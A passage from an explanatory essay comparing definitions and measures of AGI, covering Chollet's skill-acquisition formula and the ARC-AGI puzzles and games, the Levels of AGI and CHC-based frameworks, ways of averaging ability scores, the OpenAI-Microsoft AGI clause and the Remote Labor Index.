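- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and *ω* is the value the tester places on reaching it.
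- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ runs over all such courses, so a system that only sometimes succeeds scores less.
- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. Imagine having the system as it was before training and the shortest program that handles all the training examples. If writing the solution would still take another 600 bits, *GD* is 0.6.
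- *P* stands for priors, also from 0 to 1. If the system starts out with 200 bits' worth of the solution, *P* is 0.2.
- *E* is experience, the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and divided by the length of the solution. If a slow learner fails to absorb something, it counts again the next time, so *E* can exceed 1.

For example, suppose two systems are certain to reach the required skill, and *ω* and *θ* are both 1. Both systems face a difficulty (*GD*) of 0.6 and start with priors of 0.2. The fast learner needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The slow learner needs experience of 2.8, so it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. A test of skill alone would rate them equal. A system that could already do the task would have a *GD* close to 0, so it would score almost nothing.

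Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet concludes that the simplest program that fits past examples can do poorly on new ones, so he is warier of Occam's razor than Legg and Hutter are.

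His formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to calculate than theirs. He concedes that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, so he suggests comparing only systems with similar priors, on tasks that none of them has seen, and checking which needs the least experience.

### Puzzles with hidden rules

Chollet published his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (later called ARC-AGI-1), with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle usually has about three example pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

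One of the simpler puzzles shows a red shape and a blue shape some way apart, and then the two touching. The solver first has to see the coloured cells as two objects, then compare the grids to find that the red object has moved towards the blue one. The rule "move until it touches the blue object" works for any gap, while "move four cells" could fit the first pair but would fail on a pair with a wider gap. The solver then chooses the answer grid's height and width and fills in every cell, and gets no credit if any cell is wrong.

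The puzzle requires some prior knowledge, for example that objects hold together and can block each other. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge his puzzles require to core knowledge, a set of basic assumptions that some developmental psychologists believe people are born with. It covers objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as inside and outside. The puzzles use no words or cultural symbols. Chollet published 800 puzzles and kept another 200 hidden so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

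These precautions did not work as well as he had hoped. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report that entrants in the first contest, in 2020, solved 49% of the hidden puzzles between them, mostly by brute force. Their programs combined simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until some combination reproduced all the examples. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three, which a computer can test quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that most took only one or two steps of reasoning. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four contests, and each of the roughly 10,000 scores they gave out revealed a little about those puzzles.

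ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning. With 100 operations to choose from, there are already ten billion possible sequences of five. In one puzzle, the solver has to find a framed area with holes in it, cut away everything outside the frame, resize some coloured shapes, and fit each into the hole that matches it.

ARC-AGI-2 also came with much better data on human performance. Only two people had taken the hidden part of ARC-AGI-1, scoring 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles, and kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it. ARC Prize therefore describes ARC-AGI-2 as 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person would not necessarily solve every puzzle. Across all attempts, people got 66% of the test grids right.

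### Games scored by the number of actions

In 2019 Chollet noted a weakness of his puzzles. They give the solver all the evidence at once, whereas in life people have to find it. He suggested letting the solver experiment and counting how much feedback it needed, which would be closer to his definition. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does this with 135 games. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the games test a solver's ability to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

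The organisers had new games made because existing ones cannot be used to tell learning from memory. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, made this point about Pokémon, which developers had been using to show off their models. Pokémon appears in the models' training data, as AI Engineer notes in its summary of his talk. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also compared their games with one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs.

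In a game called tu93, for example, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, with no text. The player begins by pressing keys to see what moves, and soon finds that the game is a kind of maze. It has nine levels and contains guards, which follow their own rules, and moving patrols. Nothing happens until the player acts, so the player has time to predict where a patrol will be before taking a step. Nine of the 13 people who tried tu93 in ARC Prize's study finished it.

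The score depends on the number of actions a system takes, including those it spends exploring. Thinking is free, however long it takes. For each completed level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the system took. The level score is:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 1, one that takes 20 scores 0.25, and one that takes 100 would score 0.01. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. In official tests the system has to stop after five times the human median, by which point it could have earned only 4% anyway. (The paper's printed equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but its text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15.)

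Later levels count for more, because they combine everything the player has learned so far. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1, 2 and 4 of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 0) / 15, or about 52%. Without finishing level 5, it could not have scored more than 10/15, or about 67%, however few actions it took on the other levels. The total score is the average over all the games.

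To set the baseline, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and earned $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's number of actions, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let a lucky early choice set the standard.

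The same study lists people's results for the 25 public games, which are meant to be easier than the hidden ones. These add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Each level's baseline excludes people who got stuck on that level. A system that matches the baseline on every level therefore does better than a typical member of the public, who would often fail to finish.

### What the definition requires

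ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is Chollet's idea with people as the standard of comparison. On its website, ARC Prize calls the ability to automate most economically valuable work "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". Under ARC Prize's definition, as under Goertzel and Pennachin's account, a system could do every existing job and still not be AGI. A system that had not yet learned any job would qualify under ARC Prize's definition if it could learn all of them as quickly as people do.

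One objection is that puzzles and games on coloured grids are a very small sample of "any skill", since they leave out language, other people, physical skill and anything that takes months to learn. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown that success at his puzzles predicts success at anything else. He hoped it would, partly because people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks. But he rejects the same inference from people to machines in the case of chess. Legg and Hutter had likewise warned that a computer might pass an IQ test with a collection of special-purpose programs and be "next to useless" otherwise.

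Researchers also disagree about which skill the games measure. A person sees a picture, while a language model may receive it as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The technical paper had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because a model that made no progress in one game solved nearly all of it once researchers built a harness with a suitable strategy. But the same harness made no difference in another game, so the one success is not conclusive.

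Chollet's answer to the charge of narrowness is to keep making new tests. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues repeat a criterion he proposed in December 2024: AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A system that fails a test people find easy is therefore not AGI, but if it passes, testers still have to look for other tasks it might fail. This is a sensible way to do research, because developers cannot tailor a system to a test that nobody has invented yet. It is less satisfactory as a definition, since testers might fail to find such a task simply for lack of imagination.

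### Counting what a model already knows

Pre-training causes a harder problem, because the score doesn't account for it. Chollet's formula does, at least in principle. It treats whatever knowledge the model had before the task as priors, but counts only the part that helps with the solution. For a maze, earlier practice on thousands of similar mazes would count for a great deal, while knowledge of French history would count for almost nothing.

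The effect can be large. Suppose again that a model needs experience of only 0.2 to learn a game. If its priors are 0.2 and the difficulty is 0.6, it scores 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5, like the fast learner above. If training had already given it 80% of the solution, its priors would be 0.8 and the difficulty could be at most 0.2, the part left to work out. Its score would then be at most 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2, even though it might finish the game in the same number of actions.

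Chollet and his colleagues report what they consider strong evidence that the training data for Google's Gemini 3 included a lot of ARC material. When they tested the model on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or any colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code that ARC uses. They say they cannot tell how much the ARC material helped or whether Google intended it to. A developer could go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers, and train on the reasoning that worked. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not protect the benchmark against this if they closely resemble the public ones.

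ARC-AGI-3 therefore has only 25 public games, and its 110 hidden games are deliberately different from them. Half of the hidden games are for testing commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so they carry a small risk of leaks. The other half are for a contest with tighter security. The official leaderboard leaves out results on the public games, and ARC Prize tries to discount systems that developers have specially prepared. But ARC Prize cannot inspect a company's training data, so it relies on clues like Gemini's colours.

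People also have prior knowledge, such as the expectation that arrow keys will move something. Chollet replies that tasks based on core knowledge give little advantage to people who know more. The ARC-AGI-2 study supports him, as it found no clear relationship between participants' performance and their occupations, programming skills or experience with puzzles, though none of them had practised on a million puzzles made to resemble the test.

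## The view that AGI is the full range of human cognitive abilities

Chollet's formula gives a system no credit for what it already knows. Other researchers treat knowledge as one human ability among many, alongside reasoning, memory and perception, and would call a system AGI if it matched some group of people in all of them. They have to decide which abilities to list, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results. Three frameworks published since 2023 make these choices differently, so the same scores could qualify a system as AGI under one framework but not another.

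### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. Deep Blue had very high performance and no generality. The first version of ChatGPT would attempt almost anything in words, but did much of it badly. The Google DeepMind team's levels apply to narrow and general systems alike:

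| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | Online workers doing tasks by hand |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
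| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes passable Japanese does better than most of the world's adults, who cannot write it at all, but it might still fall below the median of people fluent in Japanese.

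To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The team judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so it rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, points out that the paper's 2025 revision still puts current systems at Emerging. But the revision dates its assessment to September 2023, so it is poor evidence about any model released since.

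Morris and colleagues can fit other definitions into their table because it has several levels. They think Competent AGI is closest to what most people have meant by the term, and that OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, belongs at level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore just have different levels in mind.

The paper does not include a test. It leaves open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, though it says the share will probably be very high but below 100%. It also says that finding tasks people can typically do but a system cannot is enough to show that the system has not reached a level. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because if the pass mark were 95%, a critic could find dozens of failures in a system that had passed.

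### Ten abilities from research on human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Bengio, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It sets tasks and a pass mark. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests.

Psychologists built CHC theory by giving many people many different tests and looking at which scores go together. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, but some tests are more closely related than others. Suppose two vocabulary tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, as do two puzzle tests, but each vocabulary test has a correlation of only 0.4 with each puzzle test. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together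 exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) One ability for words, one for puzzles and a weaker general influence on both would explain this pattern, whereas a single ability would not explain why tests of the same kind are so much more closely related. Factor analysis is the statistical method for finding such hidden variables, or factors, in a large table of correlations. CHC theory arranges these factors in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

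Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of the broad abilities and give each 10% of the total. A score of 100% means AGI. They tested GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from August 2025:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing, correcting errors | 6% | 10% |
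| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas fluently, recalling facts without inventing them | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0% | 4% |
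| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Deliberate reasoning is one of the ten abilities and counts for 10% of the total. The paper describes it as controlling one's attention to solve problems that habit alone cannot solve, which is close to what Bengio means by System 2. The 10% is divided into 4% for induction, 2% for deduction, 2% for working out what other people know or believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation. In the planning example, the system must fit a two-week trip to three cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend. GPT-5 earned the 1% for planning but nothing for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told only whether each choice was right. Astra would probably do better on adaptation, since the ARC-AGI-3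 games also make the player infer rules from feedback.

A system that could not plan at all could therefore score 99%, and one with no on-the-spot reasoning could score 90%. This is surprising in a paper co-written by Bengio and Marcus. Neither system would be AGI, because AGI requires 100%, but someone who read only the total might think the first was almost AGI.

Long-term memory storage counts for 10% of the score, as much as reasoning. Of this, 4% is for associations, such as putting a name to someone met yesterday, 3% for the gist of stories and events, and 3% for exact recall of things like an address. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero because their weights do not change while people use them. Users can partly make up for this by putting everything relevant, such as all the code for a project, into the model's input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which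 a strength (here, working memory for text) compensates for a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They see web search as a similar way to compensate for unreliable recall. GPT-5 earned none of the 4% available for not making facts up.

The 57% score describes one model in 2025, and no official score exists for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that several proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not been directly tested on Astra.

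Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, has forecast when a model will come close to full marks. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed GPT-5's gaps and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably close all of them except long-term memory storage, which they thought would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. On one set of spatial puzzles, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 reached 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Progress was slower on judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, where the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

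The tests are descriptions of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model by hand. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may reach different totals. The standard is also higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, rather than someone with a college degree. That person could solve problems in calculus, discuss ancient Greek sculpture, keep a beat, and tell which of two notes is higher. Many graduates could not do all of these, so they would not meet this definition of AGI.

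### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with real people. Their list of ten faculties draws on neuroscience and experimental psychology as well as intelligence tests. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Planning comes under executive functions, along with suppressing impulses and switching between ways of thinking. Learning is separate from memory, so a system that remembered everything it was told but never acquired a skill would fall short on learning.

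Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Decisions like this affect a model's result. Without speed, GPT-5's average under the CHC framework would rise from 57% to 60%.

To measure a faculty, testers would use a range of tasks in different formats, keep them private so that no model could train on them, and have an independent party check the results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education. A system's result for the faculty would be the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. The ten results would form a cognitive profile, with no overall score.

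The paper sets no threshold for AGI, but it comments on three performance profiles. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the human sample on each faculty, though its developers would need to investigate further before drawing conclusions.

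Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If people's results on the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so, since each faculty would halve the number who remain. People who are good at one faculty tend to be good at others, which raises the share. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, it would be only one in 11. Under this framework, a system that beat the median on nine faculties and narrowly missed it on the tenth would have a visible weakness, as would most people in the sample.

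Burnell and colleagues published no results from applying the framework to real systems, and the three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical ones. They judged the existing tests inadequate, with the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five abilities, with the winners due on 1 June. Even if the contest produced good tests, researchers would still need to test the human sample and complete the full profiles.

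### Combining the scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add up their ten scores, which is the same as taking an ordinary average of ten percentages. For GPT-5 these are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, and the average is 57. The geometric mean, another common average, multiplies the ten numbers and takes the tenth root. Because one of GPT-5's scores is zero, this method would give it an overall score of 0% rather than 57%.

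The ordinary average and the geometric mean differ in how much strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an ordinary average of 50, the same as a system that scores 50 on both. Its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30, while the balanced system still gets 50. The harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, penalizes unevenness more and gives the uneven system 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18.

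All three are cases of one formula, the generalised mean, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies to the CHC scores:

AGI*ₚ* = [ (*s*₁*ᵖ* + *s*₂*ᵖ* + … + *s*ₙ*ᵖ*) / *n* ]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores, and *p* controls how far a high score can offset a low one. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the system's lowest score.

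Fares Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average height of the curve as *p* goes from −1 to 1, rather than its height at a single value of *p*. Using a slightly earlier version of the scores, he gets 58% for GPT-5 at *p* = 1, 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0, and zero at −0.5 and −1. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. He also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks for four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found weak spots that the models' average scores did not show.

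By the argument above, his score at *p* = 0 should be zero. He gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, which he justifies as the smallest competence a test could detect. The result depends heavily on the size of that number. With the final CHC scores, replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, and replacing it with a hundredth gives about 39%. No test of long-term memory is precise enough to tell those two scores apart.

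Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average across ten abilities are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to match.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. Learning a job takes both reasoning and memory, and a machine that can't remember yesterday's instructions gets little benefit from excelling at calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst part, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

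But under a geometric mean, a deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing would score zero overall, which nobody would accept as a measure of that person's intelligence. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities, because the more parts there are, the more likely it is that one will score zero. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning as an ordinary average of its parts. Fourati recalculates this as a geometric mean and gets 19% with the paper's weights and 5% without them, because GPT-5 scored zero on the small adaptation test.

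The choice of rule also affects which improvements look important. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to 30% and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. A company could therefore present the same change as a modest gain or as a leap to halfway to AGI, depending on which average it reported.

### Do factors found in people describe machines?

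CHC theory describes how people differ. A capacity that everyone had to the same degree would produce no differences in test scores and therefore no factor, however much people relied on it. The theory also depends on correlations that may not hold outside our species. Someone who can repeat eight digits backwards probably has a good working memory for other things too, whereas a memory chip can hold a billion digits and do nothing else with them. Morris and colleagues cautioned in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them as benchmarks.

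The same test can measure different abilities in people and in AI models. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern, to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models did worse than most people when they saw the puzzles as images, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when they got the same puzzles as text. A low score suggests weak reasoning in a person with normal sight, who can see the shapes easily, but in these models it mostly indicated weak vision. Khoja and Hiscott think weak vision may also explain the points GPT-5 lost for reasoning. If so, the CHC profile lists part of GPT-5's weakness in vision as a weakness in reasoning.

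Researchers can test whether machines have similar factors by analysing their scores as psychologists analyse people's. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this with 39 language models released between February 2019 and December 2025, treating each model as a person and each of 14 benchmarks as a test. He took the scores from published reports, which covered only 42% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. He then used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. Its first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. With four tests, this component would account for 100% of the variation if the scores were perfectly correlated, and about 25% if they were unrelated.

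Like people, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Among eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs had positive correlations, averaging 0.82. On a set of five, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. David Krakauer also cites a larger study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor accounting for 66% of the variation among 591 models. They suggested calling it general achievement instead of intelligence because the tests mostly reflected acquired knowledge and gave little evidence of skill with new problems.

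This general factor could have a mundane explanation. If researchers gave vocabulary and running tests to children aged five to 15, the scores would correlate strongly because the older children would do better at both. Similarly, newer language models are better than older ones at almost everything. Models also learn from much the same text, and their developers work towards the same benchmarks. Krakauer acknowledges all of this.

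He tried to reduce the effect of age by dividing the models into four periods and repeating the analysis with four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, it accounted for only 64%, and a second component appeared that seemed to separate long chains of reasoning from breadth of recall. This drop, the "fall" in his title, would mean that machine abilities were becoming less correlated as developers trained models for particular strengths. But the last period includes only four models, which allows at most three components, so the first has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Krakauer says the split cannot be confirmed statistically. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by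 then, which leaves little variation to analyse.

His more basic point is that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities across a population, which don't depend on how many abilities anyone has. A single model can't have such a correlation, so GPT-5 could get full marks in all ten CHC abilities without showing general intelligence in that sense.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also argue that testing each ability separately stops a system from using its strengths to hide its weaknesses, as it can on a broad task. Neither argument requires abilities to group together in machines as they do in people. An employer who needs a French-speaking driver will ask for both skills, whether or not good drivers tend to speak French. Similarly, if AGI means having human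 abilities, a list based on research into people is a sensible place to start, even if those abilities are unrelated in machines.

The objection does count against using a few short tests to stand for a broad ability. A tester can rely on known correlations to fill in the rest for people, but a machine needs a separate test for each part, and in more than one format, as the matrices show. The objection also counts against using the total score. People's abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a person's total is a fair guide to how they will do on any one part. GPT-5's total of 57% was a poor guide, because it had full marks for mathematics and none for remembering what a user told it the day before.

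## The view that AGI is the ability to do human work

Some researchers would judge machines the way employers judge applicants, by whether they can do the job. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI, proposed this in a 2005 article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. Under his "employment test", AI programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as the Foresight Institute quotes him.

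Nilsson reasoned that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do most of the things that people do for pay. Researchers can measure partial success on his test by tracking the fraction of jobs that machines do acceptably. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers the full test more demanding than requiring a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. Nilsson called for general-purpose systems that could learn any of the jobs, much as a new employee does, rather than thousands of programs that each do one job.

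OpenAI's 2018 charter keeps the emphasis on work but leaves out learning. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. This standard is higher than Nilsson's, since he required only acceptable work, but systems don't have to meet it for all work. The definition covers physical work as well as work at a computer.

"Most" is ambiguous because it could refer to the number of jobs or to the wages they pay. In an economy of 50 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year, 40 clerks who earn $50,000 and 10 surgeons who earn $400,000, a system that outperformed the cleaners and the clerks could do 90% of the jobs. But those jobs would account for only $3.5 million of the $7.5 million in wages, or 47%, so the system would fall short if work were measured by pay.

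### The clause in the Microsoft contract

This ambiguity matters more in a contract than in a mission statement. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to raise money. Willison (2026) traces what happened to the pre-AGI limit in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

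In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as being achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit can be measured, but it is a poor guide to ability. Competition could push the price of a system that did everyone's job down to its running costs, leaving no profit. A system might also earn $100 billion even if it could only place advertisements.

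In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would continue sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

The panel's verdict soon ceased to matter for these payments. Under the old terms, a finding that AGI had arrived would have ended them. Under terms that OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026, it pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". CNBC's source put the share at 20%, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft also has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These fixed dates replaced the companies' earlier tests, a profit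 target and a panel of experts. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead.

### Judging a system by its work

The definition's main attraction is that it avoids disputes about how a system works internally. A client can judge a floor plan without knowing whether the system that drew it reasons or matches patterns. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question "can it think" with "can it hold down a job". Whether AI can do human jobs affects wages, taxes and how people spend their days, so it matters to many people who have no interest in puzzle tests. Jobs also require several abilities together. Someone who redesigns a bathroom, for example, has to read a plan, picture the room and check that the drawings agree with one another.

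One difficulty is that work changes as machines take it over. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. Driverless farm machines could outperform people at most of the work done then, yet nobody would call them AGI. Mazeika and colleagues, who designed the Remote Labor Index, give the example of the electronic calculator. It replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the jobs they retrained for.

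A definition based on work therefore needs to specify the date of its list of jobs. If the list never changes, special-purpose machines might eventually cover most of it. If the list is updated as the economy changes, it will lose jobs that machines have made cheap and gain jobs that they can't yet do, so a system could improve for years without getting closer to doing most of the jobs on it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting and that clients were asking for new combinations of skills.

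A system could also meet the charter's definition without learning anything new, since a developer could train a model for one occupation after another until it covered most of the economy. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have the general skills to take on new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for all remote work but less convincing for a bare majority of work, which could consist largely of routine tasks.

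### The Remote Labor Index

To build the index, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI started with Upwork's 64 categories of work. They removed categories that require physical labour, teamwork or dealing with clients, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed content writing and related categories, because AI could already do many of those projects.

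The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and bought 550 of their past projects for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, the researchers had 240. They keep 230 of these private so that developers can't train on them.

Each project comes with a brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another wanted a web game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

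Three people compare each piece of AI work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

In the first round, the judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost all the work failed, and two judges who each failed 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by reviewing every pass and re-examining work from 50 randomly chosen projects, where they found none that the judges had wrongly failed.

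In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects (2.5%). Judges found that 46% of the work from all the agents was of poor quality and 36% had missing parts. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, advertisements and interactive charts.

By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Fable 5.1 had scored 17.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 21.3%, slightly ahead of Astra. With so few projects, chance could move Fable 5.2's score by about six points in either direction, but its lead over the others is much larger than that.

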